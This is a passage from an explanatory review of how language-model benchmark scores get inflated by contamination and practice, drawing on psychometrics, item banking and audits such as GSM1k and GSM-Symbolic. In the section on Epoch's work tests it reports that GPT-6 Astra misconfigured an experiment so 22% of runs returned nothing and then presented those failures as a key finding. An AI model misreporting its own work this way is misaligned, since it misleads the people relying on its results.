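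The best-known audit of a language-model benchmark is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They matched the two sets on the number of steps in the solution, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems. As a further check, they showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

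The largest fall in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points, though the first version of the paper reported 13. Several families of models, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, lost accuracy at almost every size. The strongest models, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lost little or nothing. Even the models that lost most could solve many new problems. For example, Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

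Sampling error limits what these figures can show about any one model. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for a model that scores about 70% on both sets, the difference has a 95% margin of about 3.6 points. A drop of 2 points is within that margin, while a drop of 8 is well outside it. A consistent drop across a model family is stronger evidence than a drop in one model, although related models tend to fail on the same items.

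The researchers also tested whether memorisation explained the gaps by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps. The squared rank correlation was 0.36, so this probability accounts for about a third of the variation in how the models rank by gap. The rest may come from chance, training on problems that closely resemble GSM8K, or developers choosing the model version that scored best on it. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) cites GSM1k as having exposed memorisation, a stronger conclusion than a correlation of this size supports.

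The strongest models' scores did not drop on GSM1k, but those models may still have seen GSM8K. If a model can solve 95% of unseen problems, memorizing the whole test would add only 5 points. Memorizing a fifth of it would add 1 point, which GSM1k could not detect. The absence of a drop shows only that those models' scores were close to what they could get on new problems of the same kind.

### Gains from random rewards

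An audit can also check whether a training method really improves a model. One such method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's correct answers to practice problems. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards and 29 from rewards for correct answers. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Meta's Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

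In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested the Qwen model for suspected contamination by giving it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the questions correctly. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

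The researchers then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, and repeated the reinforcement learning on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random and wrong rewards did not. The researchers concluded that random rewards had probably raised the earlier scores by making the model more likely to produce answers it had already memorized.

The completion test is strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500. The evidence about what caused the gains is weaker, because the generated problems test long calculations, whereas MATH-500 includes geometry, probability and algebra. Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to random rewards encouraging the Qwen model to reason by writing out computer code, which already helped it with competition problems. If writing code helps less with plain arithmetic, the gains would disappear on the generated problems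 whether or not the model had memorised MATH-500. New competition problems matched to MATH-500, as GSM1k was matched to GSM8K, would separate the two explanations better.

### Fresh items without a match

People take a long time to write matched problems, so some researchers have models write the questions. In CoEval, Apartsin and Aperstein's system, several models take turns writing questions for a particular use, answering them and grading one another's answers. None of the generated questions repeated the wording of an item in the five public benchmarks the researchers checked. A model could still have paraphrased a memorized question, which a search for identical wording would miss.

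CoEval is meant to rank models for a particular job, and does not estimate how inflated an old score is. Estimating inflation requires old and new items that differ only in whether the models could have seen them. In CoEval's results, the best model varied by subject, with three different models coming first across four subject areas. A model that leads on a public benchmark and falls behind on fresh questions from another field may therefore simply be weaker in that field.

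GSM1k and *Reasoning or Memorization?* meet this standard to different degrees, but both tested models that are now old. CoEval also ranked old models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, in most of its experiments. Current models solve nearly all of GSM8K, so repeating the GSM1k audit on them would reveal little. A useful audit would need matched items for a much harder benchmark, and people who can write those are scarcer and more expensive.

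### Practice that raises both scores

GSM1k resembles the parallel form of Test B more than it resembles the old Test C. It copies the style, difficulty and format of GSM8K so that any drop in score would be due to exposure to the original questions. Training a model on hundreds of thousands of school word problems will raise its scores on both sets equally, so the gap between them will stay at zero.

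This kind of coaching can have a large effect. Newer models led older ones by 19 points on GSM8K, but the lead disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same practice. Without that practice, the lead would probably have been about as large on GSM1k, because its problems are of the same type.

| Cause of a higher score | New items in the same style | Another test of the same subject |
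|---|---|---|
| The test taker has more ability | Score stays high | Score stays high |
| The test taker remembers items | Score drops | Score drops |
| The test taker has practised the format or task type | Score stays high | Score drops |
| Teaching or training has neglected untested topics | Score stays high | Score drops if the test covers those topics |

Neither comparison is enough alone. New questions in the same style isolate the effect of exposure to the original questions but miss everything else. A different test can detect practice on the format or task type, but scores on it may also drop because it is harder or covers other material. Koretz and colleagues accounted for differences in difficulty by equating their alternate test in two districts where schools had little reason to prepare students for Test B. Evaluators of language models have trouble finding a similar comparison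 group of unprepared models, because most developers practise for the same public benchmarks.

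## Whether a higher score means more ability

An audit test can show that scores have risen too far, but not what the extra points reflect. Psychologists have studied this question most closely for simple retesting, where people retake a test without coaching or cheating.

Reeve and Lam (2005) describe a puzzle in *The psychometric paradox of practice effects due to retesting*. People score higher on ability tests when they retake them, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, yet psychologists think an adult's general ability hardly changes over a few weeks. They use "general ability" to mean whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and an afternoon of practising number problems shouldn't increase it.

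To find out what a gain in scores reflects, psychologists check whether the test still measures ability in the same way at the later sitting, whether the gain is largest on the subtests that depend most on general ability, and whether the later score predicts performance outside the test as well as the earlier one did.

### Whether the test still works the same way

Psychologists often write a person's score on one subtest as

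X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ is the person's ability and ε is random error. The loading, λ, is the number of points one more unit of ability adds, and α is the expected score of someone whose ability is zero. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to explain measurement invariance. A test is invariant if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. For a retest, the groups are the two sittings.

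Suppose α is 20 and λ is 4, so someone of ability 0 has an expected score of 20. If practice raises α to 22 and changes nothing else, that person's expected score rises to 22, and anyone who uses the old equation will conclude that their ability has risen by half a unit, even though it hasn't changed. The loading is also the same, so the subtest separates strong from weak people as well as before. Researchers call equal loadings metric invariance, and a stricter form also requires α to be equal.

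Reeve and Lam gave people the same set of ability tests several times. Scores went up, but the tests kept their measurement properties and the estimates of people's ability were stable. Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad got a different result in 2007 with people applying to medical school in Belgium, whose retest scores depended less on general ability and more on memory than their first scores had. Applicants who have failed once have good reason to memorise what they can, which may explain the difference.

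*Reducing the effect size of the retest effect* (Arendasy and Sommer, 2017) reports that score gains on the retest were much smaller when the first sitting used an adaptive test. The invariance analyses were consistent with people learning while they take the test.

A test that fails an invariance check has changed what it measures, but a test can pass even when the gain is false. If practice adds 2 points to a subtest with a loading of 4 and 1 point to a subtest with a loading of 2, the data look exactly as if everyone's ability had risen by half a unit.

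### Whether the gain follows general ability

If general ability had risen, people should have gained most on the subtests that depend most on it. Te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) tested this in *Score gains on g-loaded tests*, a meta-analysis of 64 test–retest studies with 26,990 people. They correlated each subtest's loading on general ability with the size of its gain. After correction for statistical artefacts, the correlation was −1.00, meaning that people gained least on the subtests that depended most on general ability. They concluded that none of the gain was in general ability.

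The direction of this result fits the finding that vocabulary, which depends heavily on general ability, hardly improves with retesting. But the conclusion is too strong, because a correlation reflects only how gains vary between subtests. Suppose general ability rises by 0.2 standard deviations, which adds 0.2λ to a subtest whose loading on general ability is λ, and familiarity adds 0.5 − 0.4λ. The total gain is then 0.5 − 0.2λ, which has a correlation of −1 with λ even though part of every gain comes from general ability. The meta-analysis supports only the weaker claim that something other than general ability dominates the gains.

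The corrections mostly divide the observed correlation by a number below one, so the correlation in the raw data was weaker than −1.00 suggests.

Practice can also change how strongly a task is related to general ability. *The Effect of Retest Practice on the Speed-Ability Relationship* reports that 83 men who practised reaction-time tasks became faster on all of them. After practice, the link between speed and general intelligence became statistically significant for a task of continuous attention, but weakened for a letter-comparison task, the one practice affected most. With 83 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2, so these shifts may be partly chance. Still, they are a reason not to assume that practice always makes a test a worse measure of ability.

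### Whether the later score predicts better

When confusion or anxiety has lowered a first score, the second should be the better guide to ability. Suppose that ability contributes a variance of 80 to people's first scores, and that unfamiliarity with the test and random error each contribute 20, all independently. The correlation between score and ability is then √(80/120), or 0.82. If a second sitting removes the unfamiliarity, the correlation rises to √(80/100), or 0.89. But if some people also benefit from remembered answers, and this adds an independent variance of 40, the correlation falls to √(80/140), or 0.76. Whether the second score is the better guide therefore depends on the test and the people taking it.

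Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005) studied this question in admissions to medical studies in Belgium, in *Retest effects in operational selection settings*. People who took the tests twice gained half a standard deviation on the cognitive ability test, and a third on both a knowledge test and a situational judgement test, which asks what one should do in a described situation. On the knowledge test, the second score predicted later academic performance significantly better than the first. Much of the knowledge gain was probably real, because someone who fails a knowledge test can learn the material before retaking it.

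The same study also found that, among people with the same score, those who had passed on their first attempt later did better in their studies than those who had passed on their second. Inflated retest scores may explain part of this difference, but some of it would appear without any inflation. If one applicant scores 60 and another scores 50 and then 60, the best estimate of the second applicant's ability is somewhere between 50 and 60, because luck affects both scores.

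*Retaking ability tests in a selection setting* (Hausknecht, Trevor and Farr, 2002) found the opposite pattern among 4,726 candidates for law enforcement jobs. Of the 1,515 who were hired, those who had needed more attempts did better in training and were less likely to leave. The researchers had expected this because they reasoned that people who keep trying are persistent and committed. Persistence helps in police training whether or not a retest score is accurate, so an outcome such as training performance can support a score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

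### Building an argument for a score

No single check settles what a gain means, so psychologists combine several. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl proposed placing a construct in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between the construct, other constructs and things people can observe. A theory of mathematical ability might predict that high scorers will do well on other mathematics tests, less well on vocabulary, and better than average in engineering courses. Each prediction that comes true supports both the theory and the test, while a failed prediction means that one of them is wrong.

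A successful prediction supports a theory more strongly if it would probably have failed were the theory false. Sühr and colleagues give an example of a prediction that offers weak support. The makers of an imaginary benchmark, IntelliBench, claim that it measures general intelligence, citing the fact that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on theirs. If those other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the correlation is evidence against the claim. The correlation would also be unsurprising if all the benchmarks mainly reflected how much computing power was used to train each model.

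Kane turned this approach into a procedure, which he describes in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013). The test maker states the intended claim, writes out the steps of reasoning that lead from the test answers to that claim, lists what each step assumes, and tests the weakest assumptions first. One false assumption can invalidate the claim even if the others are true.

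Suppose a developer claims that its new model is better at mathematical reasoning because it scores 80% on GSM8K, while its predecessor scored 70%. The claim is justified only if the marking was right, the gain would hold on other problems of the same kind, and reasoning produced the gain. Bean and colleagues note that GSM8K's makers attribute its difficulty to reading comprehension as well as reasoning, and they recommend rating how much of each skill each problem demands. The developer could then check whether the new model gained most on the problems that need the most reasoning, much as te Nijenhuis and colleagues compared gains with loadings. A gain concentrated on the wordiest problems would instead support a claim that the model had improved at reading.

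### How benchmark makers support their claims

Bean and colleagues looked for arguments of this kind in the 445 benchmarks they reviewed. To find these benchmarks, they searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences for relevant terms, which left 2,189 articles. They then used a language model to remove clearly unsuitable articles, and 29 experts reviewed the rest.

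Their results can be arranged by Kane's steps.

| Step in the argument | What it assumes | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | Marking rewards correct work and nothing else | 81.3% used exact matching for at least some items |
| Generalisation: from these items to all similar items | The items represent the wider set | 12.3% took all their items from data that happened to be available |
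| Extrapolation: from the test to other performance | The score agrees with evidence from elsewhere | 35.2% compared results with similar benchmarks, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting |

Kane's last step goes from the score to a decision, such as which model a hospital should buy. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so a buyer would usually have to supply the evidence for this step.

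Many benchmarks also lack a clear definition of what they measure. About a fifth had no definition at all, and 47.8% of those with one measured something whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted articles that merely suggested their design was closer to what users want.

The review's percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed with each other. When two of them coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

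### Separating size, capability and error

Kearns used statistics to extract capabilities from benchmark results on the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The leaderboard had tested 4,576 models before it closed in March 2025. Kearns used the scores of the 4,395 models with complete results, taken from 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. These subtasks include detecting sarcasm, following objects as people swap them, and naming a shape from the code that draws it.

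Researchers had already tried two kinds of statistical model on such data. Factor analysis, which psychologists use, treats each score as a mixture of a few hidden capabilities plus error. It doesn't account for the size of the AI model, although larger models do better on most tasks. Observational scaling laws, which computer scientists developed, reduce the scores to a few components and use these to predict performance on other tasks. They don't account for error in the scores, so a quirk of one benchmark can distort the capability estimates.

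Kearns combined the two in what he calls the structured capabilities model:

capability = w × log(model size) + residual

score = loadings × capabilities + error

Size can raise a capability, the capability can raise scores on several subtasks, and anything specific to one subtask goes into that subtask's error term. Kearns also converted each score B to log((B − c) / (1 − B)), where c is the score from guessing, because scores flatten out near c and near 100%. On a subtask with two options, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 75% becomes 0 because it is halfway between guessing and 100%.

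Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the subtasks and was related to model size. This factor could be mistaken for general intelligence, but in the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps, which mostly only the largest models could do.

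Kearns's results show that the dominant factor broke up because he converted the scores. When he converted them but left size out of the model, the three largest factors still accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns instead concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size and that including size in the model exposed it. Including size did improve two measures that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but it slightly worsened the measures of fit alone.

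The prediction results are similarly mixed. Kearns hid one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of models to predict how the strongest 20% would do on the hidden subtask. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of its total advantage came from one subtask, on temporal sequences.

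The error term also gives only partial protection against contamination. If a model has trained on the answers to one subtask, the error term for that subtask can account for its unusual score. But all 19 subtasks belong to one public benchmark. A model that has trained on the whole benchmark will do better on all of them, and the analysis will count that shared improvement as capability.

### Why factor models are fragile here

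Factor analysis identifies capabilities from which scores rise and fall together across test takers, so it needs many test takers that differ independently. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, but Sühr and colleagues note that many derive from very few pretrained models. People download a model, fine-tune it slightly and submit the result.

Relatedness of this kind can greatly reduce the effective size of a sample. Suppose 4,395 models fall into 50 families of equal size, and the scores of any two models in the same family have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction for clustered samples divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × 0.5, where m is the family size, here about 88. The 4,395 models then provide about as much information on average scores as 99 unrelated ones. Significance tests that treat them as independent will greatly understate the uncertainty.

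Researchers have tried to deal with this by removing near-duplicates. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from an earlier version of the leaderboard and kept 591. They found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Burnell and colleagues had found three factors in 2023, but they used only 29 models, and their statistical model fitted poorly. The number of capabilities researchers find seems to depend on the sample, the benchmarks and the method.

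Model size is also a much more powerful common cause than anything in a human sample. The average correlation between Kearns's 19 subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. Much of the remaining correlation may come from other things developers vary along with size, such as the amount and quality of training data. If developers who buy more mathematics data also tend to buy more programming data, mathematics and programming scores will rise together even if the two skills are unrelated inside a model.

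Invariance is doubtful for the same reason. Sühr and colleagues use the example of MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over questions, a gain of 10 points in law raises the total as much as a gain of 58 points in chemistry. A model fine-tuned on legal texts will therefore appear to have gained a lot of general knowledge, and its total won't mean the same thing as an equal total from another model.

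### Two models at work

Measuring outcomes outside benchmarks avoids some of these problems, because an evaluator can see directly whether a model does useful work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own work. It also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports the latest results, from November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the index. But on tasks from Epoch's own work, which staff graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

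*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how an earlier round in October was graded. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, and 100% means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The unmet requirements can be important. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

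Familiarity with the benchmarks could explain the gap in November. If GPT-6.2 Astra had been trained more for the benchmarks in the index, its scores there would overstate its ability, and the difference would show on unfamiliar work. Hong and colleagues list training to the benchmark among the reasons benchmark scores diverge from performance on real work, along with benchmark makers' preference for tasks that are easy to grade.

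But two models whose scores are equally free of contamination can have the same average and different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, while in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch's tasks include graphic design and research planning, which depend more on judgement than on mathematics. A model that ranked where it did on the index because of its mathematics score would be at a disadvantage on these tasks, even if it had never seen a benchmark question.

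Chance may also contribute. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had about as many, and the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 points, as large as the gap itself. The graders' taste could matter too, since Epoch's staff judge a chart partly by whether it looks like an Epoch chart.

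Choosing different tasks can even reverse the models' order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 professional tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it was poor at software engineering. Epoch's result is good evidence that equal index scores don't guarantee equal usefulness at Epoch. To attribute the gap to familiarity, an evaluator would also need to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's score drops more than Fable 5.2's on new questions of the same kind as those in the index.

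### Whether to give human tests to AI at all

Sühr and colleagues object to a more basic step, treating a model's score on a test designed for people as a measure of a human trait. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot had died.

Test makers use the answers of a particular group of people to choose the items in a human test and work out how to interpret the scores. The items may not relate to one another in the same way for a language model. The trait being tested may not apply to a model either. For example, psychologists define personality through differences in how people think, feel and behave, and it is unclear what would count as a feeling in a model.

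A model can easily appear human on a personality questionnaire. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and some statements are worded in reverse, so agreement counts as a low score. Suppose half the statements are reversed and a model answers 4 to everything. Half its answers count as 4 and half as 2, for an average of 3. In one large human sample, the averages for the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score would fall within the human range regardless of what the statements were.

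This is a strong argument against comparing average scores, but a weaker one against using human tests in general. Whether measurement invariance holds has to be tested with data. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that nobody can prove a model lacks personality, and that researchers can only check whether the human measurement model fits its answers. Their evidence therefore supports requiring this check before interpreting a human test score as a measure of a trait, which is a more modest conclusion than the title of their paper suggests.

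Some uses of human tests don't involve a trait. A law firm can give a model the bar exam to find out whether it can answer bar exam questions. The firm would be mistaken only if it then assumed that the model could practise law. Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom an American judge punished for citing cases that an AI system had invented, but don't show that the lawyers had relied on the system's exam results.

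Another reply is Hardt's argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that benchmarks have driven progress because they rank models reliably, even when the scores themselves change from one test set to the next. Sühr and colleagues accept this for models trained on the same data, but they call specific accuracy figures essentially meaningless. That is too strong for their main example, the remade ImageNet test, where scores fell by a predictable amount, so a model's old score was a good guide to its new one. Their claim is better supported by other studies they cite, in which performance on a remade test was unrelated, or even inversely related, to performance on the original.

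Sühr and colleagues propose instead to develop tests for traits on which language models differ. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they can change a model's training data or the order of the answer options and observe the effect on the same model. But they would have to decide which models count as the population, and the models change every few months. Developers could also train on the new tests as easily as on the old ones, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that this would inflate the scores unless the test makers controlled for it.

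## Building a pool of unused questions

Developers can train on a new test as soon as they have its questions, so an evaluator who wants trustworthy scores for several years needs a stock of questions that developers have not seen. Testing programmes call this an item pool or item bank. They have to manage it carefully because questions cost a lot to make and become less useful with use.

### From blueprint to retirement

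The blueprint sets how many items a programme needs for each topic and level of difficulty. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) describes how the programme produces them. Subject experts write the items one at a time. A separate panel checks the facts and looks for wording that would be unfair to some test takers, and the writers revise each item until the panel accepts it. The programme then tries out the items and calibrates them, estimating each one's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates strong from weak test takers). Items that pass go into the pool. The programme then watches for sudden changes in how many people answer them correctly, and retires items that have leaked, gone out of date or reached a limit on use.

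The tryout is necessary because experts are unreliable judges of difficulty. In the studies that Sommer and Arendasy cite, the correlation between experts' predictions of difficulty and the difficulty measured in tryouts ranged from 0.10 or less to 0.80. Experts had particular trouble with items above their own ability, and people who write benchmarks for the strongest AI models will often be judging such items.

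In most of the projects that gave computer-generated items such a tryout, test makers had to discard 10% to 30%. If 20% fail, a programme that wants 2,000 usable items must start with 2,500.

### Why adaptive tests overuse their best items

An item's exposure rate is the share of sittings in which it appears. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (Stocking, 1993) explains that paper tests usually control exposure by limiting how often a form is reused and how often a person may retake the test. An adaptive test has no fixed forms, so it needs another method.

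The oldest way for the computer to choose the next item is to pick the one that gives the most information about the test taker's ability. In item response theory, the information from an item is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance of a correct answer and a is the item's discrimination. P × (1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when the test taker has an even chance. An item with a = 2 can therefore give up to 1.00 unit of information, while an item with a = 0.5 can give no more than 0.0625, a sixteenth as much. The computer may never choose the weaker item.

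Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated 2,000 people who each took 20 items from a pool of 400. If the items had been used evenly, each would have had an exposure rate of 5%. When the computer always chose the most informative item, more than half of the pool went unused, so the average rate for the rest was over 10%, and the most informative items appeared far more often than that. Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, in *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing*, point out that the testing programme has then paid for items it never uses, and that test takers can share the ones that appear often.

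The best-known remedy is the method that Sympson and Hetter proposed in 1985, which works like this:

1. The programme sets a maximum exposure rate, such as 20%.
2. It simulates thousands of sittings and counts how often the computer selects each item.
3. It gives each overused item an exposure parameter, the maximum rate divided by the selection rate. An item that the computer selects in 50% of sittings gets 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. Items below the maximum get 1.
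4. It runs the simulation again with these parameters. Whenever the computer passes over a popular item it selects another one, whose rate goes up, so the programme keeps adjusting until no item exceeds 20%.
5. In the real test, the computer selects the best item and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is smaller than the item's parameter, the test taker gets the item. Otherwise the computer moves on to the next best item and draws again.

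The parameters fit only one pool. If the programme replaces a single item, it has to run the simulations again.

A cap also requires a large enough pool. A 20-item test with a 20% cap needs at least 20 / 0.2 = 100 items. If it uses 100 items equally often, any two test takers will share four items on average. With 400 items used equally often, they would share an average of one.

An item can stay under the overall cap and still reach nearly everyone at one level of ability. If an item goes to all of the strongest 10% of test takers and nobody else, its exposure rate is only 10%. Programmes can set a separate cap for each level of ability, but this makes ability estimates less accurate. When Han did this for six groups, the error rose sharply for very weak and very strong people, because the pool had few items at their level. *Conditional item-exposure control in adaptive testing using item-ineligibility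 probabilities* reports exposure rates below 2.5% at each level of ability in an adaptive version of the American law school admission test, again with less accurate estimates.

This problem would be acute for AI because the leading models are often close in ability. Wang and colleagues, who put language models on a common scale with a bank of anchor items, also choose the most informative item at each step. They use the Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, so the most informative item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the language model's estimated ability. No item is chosen more often because it discriminates better, but two language models of equal ability will still get largely the same items.

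In human testing, capping how many people see an item helps because most of them forget it or tell nobody. But a developer that records all model inputs has the item after its models receive it once.

### How quickly a pool wears out

Suppose a pool has 2,000 items, and an evaluator draws 200 at random for each sitting and then puts them back. An item has a 90% chance of escaping any one sitting, so after k sittings the expected share of the next test that has already appeared is

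1 − 0.9ᵏ

| Sittings so far | Share of the next test already seen, random draws | Share already seen, no reuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 41% | 0% |
| 9 | 61% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | No unused items left |

If the evaluator never reuses an item, the pool lasts for ten clean sittings. Drawing at random from the full pool each time allows more sittings, but only the first is entirely clean. Ten random draws would use about 1,300 unseen items (2,000 × 0.65), while ten draws without reuse would use all 2,000.

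Reused questions inflate scores more when earlier exposure helps more. After five random draws, 41% of the next test has already appeared. If earlier exposure adds 35 points on those questions, the total score is 0.41 × 35 ≈ 14 points too high, compared with about 2 points if it adds 5.

An evaluator testing an AI model has to ask who has received the items. Many leading models run only on their developers' computers, so the evaluator sends every item through the developer's interface, and the developer may log it. Even without the answer key, the developer can have people or another model work out the answers. Developers receive users' questions on Chatbot Arena in the same way. If the evaluator runs the model on its own machines, no one else receives the items.

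Wear on the pool therefore depends much more on how many different items each developer has received than on how many times the test is run. An evaluator can run the same 200 items fifty times to average out the randomness in a model's answers, and the developer will log no new questions after the first run. Sending the same 200 items to ten developers exposes only those 200, whereas a fresh random draw for each developer would use up much more of the pool and make the models harder to compare.

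A used form remains uncontaminated for any model that finished training before its developer first received the form, provided the form had not leaked in some other way. For example, a question that reaches a developer in June cannot help a model that finished training in May.

### Generating items from templates

Writing 200 new items for every sitting is expensive, so psychologists have developed programs that generate them. The simplest programs change the name, objects and numbers in a template such as "Maria buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7. How many are left?"

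Psychologists call features that affect an item's difficulty "radicals" and surface features that don't "incidentals". Maria's name is an incidental. A second purchase with a discount would be a radical, because it adds a step. The numbers could be either, since 4 × 12 is easier than 47 × 86. Two items that differ only in incidentals should be equally hard, so a programme can calibrate the template once instead of trying out each item separately. In simulations, this made ability estimates slightly less accurate, but a few extra items made up for the loss. Sommer and Arendasy warn, however, that items from one template sometimes vary in difficulty more than the method assumes.

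A larger problem is that practising one item from a template also gives people practice on the others. When people retake a test, their scores usually rise a little over half as much on an alternate form as on an identical one. But Sommer and Arendasy report that when the alternate items differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as with identical items. People can evidently reuse the method even when the answer they remember no longer works.

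In their earlier experiment with 960 people, Arendasy and Sommer found that retest gains were smaller when the first test was adaptive. They think this is because people have attention to spare on fairly easy items and notice which methods work best. An adaptive test keeps giving them items they have only about an even chance of solving, so they have less opportunity to refine their methods. Giving a fixed test first and an adaptive one second did not prevent the gain.

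That remedy doesn't help with language models, which don't learn while they take a test. The result about surface changes is more relevant, because in training a model can learn how to solve a template's questions, as a person can through practice.

Templates are also a security risk, because a leaked template compromises every item it can generate. The projects in Sommer and Arendasy's review had between 6 and about 60 templates, so the security of a million items may depend on keeping only 60 templates secret.

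### New numbers in old templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by turning 100 of the problems into templates. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template contains the problem's variables, the constraints on their values and a step-by-step solution, so a program can insert new names and numbers and calculate the new answer.

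Models often did worse on the new versions than on the originals. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) takes this as a sign that some of their success on GSM8K came from memorisation. That is plausible, though harder arithmetic in the new versions would also lower scores. GSM8K is now mainly of historical interest, since three models that are no longer current, including GPT-4o, already scored about 90% on it in *Adaptive Coopetition* (2025).

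Changing the numbers in a problem makes a memorised answer useless, but a model can still have practised on the template. The GSM-Symbolic templates are public, and Reasoning Gym, a library of programs that generate reasoning problems, includes a version of them. A developer can use this library to generate as many practice problems as it likes. With enough practice, a model would recognise every problem type in the test, even if it had never seen the particular numbers.

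Training can raise scores on fresh instances. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.9% on GSM-Symbolic before extra training, 70.7% after fine-tuning on worked solutions, and 79.6% after training with a method that focuses on the logical relations between quantities. The paper attributes the largest gain to better reasoning and less reliance on memorised patterns. That may be right, but these scores alone can't distinguish better reasoning from familiarity with this kind of word problem.

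Holding out whole templates would make it easier to distinguish general improvement from practice on particular templates. Suppose an evaluator publishes a random 50 of its 100 templates and keeps the rest secret. A model scores 70% on both halves. After its developer trains it on the published half, it scores 90% on new items from those templates and 78% on items from the secret ones. Eight points of the gain extend to problems with an unfamiliar structure, and the other 12 are confined to the templates it practised. If the evaluator had held out only items, all 20 points would have looked like a gain in ability.

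Generating more items from the same templates adds less precision than adding the same number of unrelated items. If a model's results on two items from one template correlate at 0.5, ten items from each of 100 templates give about as much precision as 182 unrelated items. A thousand from each would give only as much as just under 200, so an evaluator who wants to measure more precisely needs more templates.

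Newer template sets solve parts of this problem. *LPDS* also uses FinChain and EngTrace, whose templates do not come from an existing benchmark, so models could not have trained on an older version of the questions. Developers can still train models on these templates after publication. *MatheMagic* (2025) generates its questions during the test from rules that contradict ordinary mathematics. For example, one rule might be that every sum is one higher than usual. A model that relies on memorised arithmetic will then get the wrong answer. But a model could be excellent at real mathematics and poor at following strange rules, so such a test measures a somewhat different construct.

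### Pools refilled from recent material

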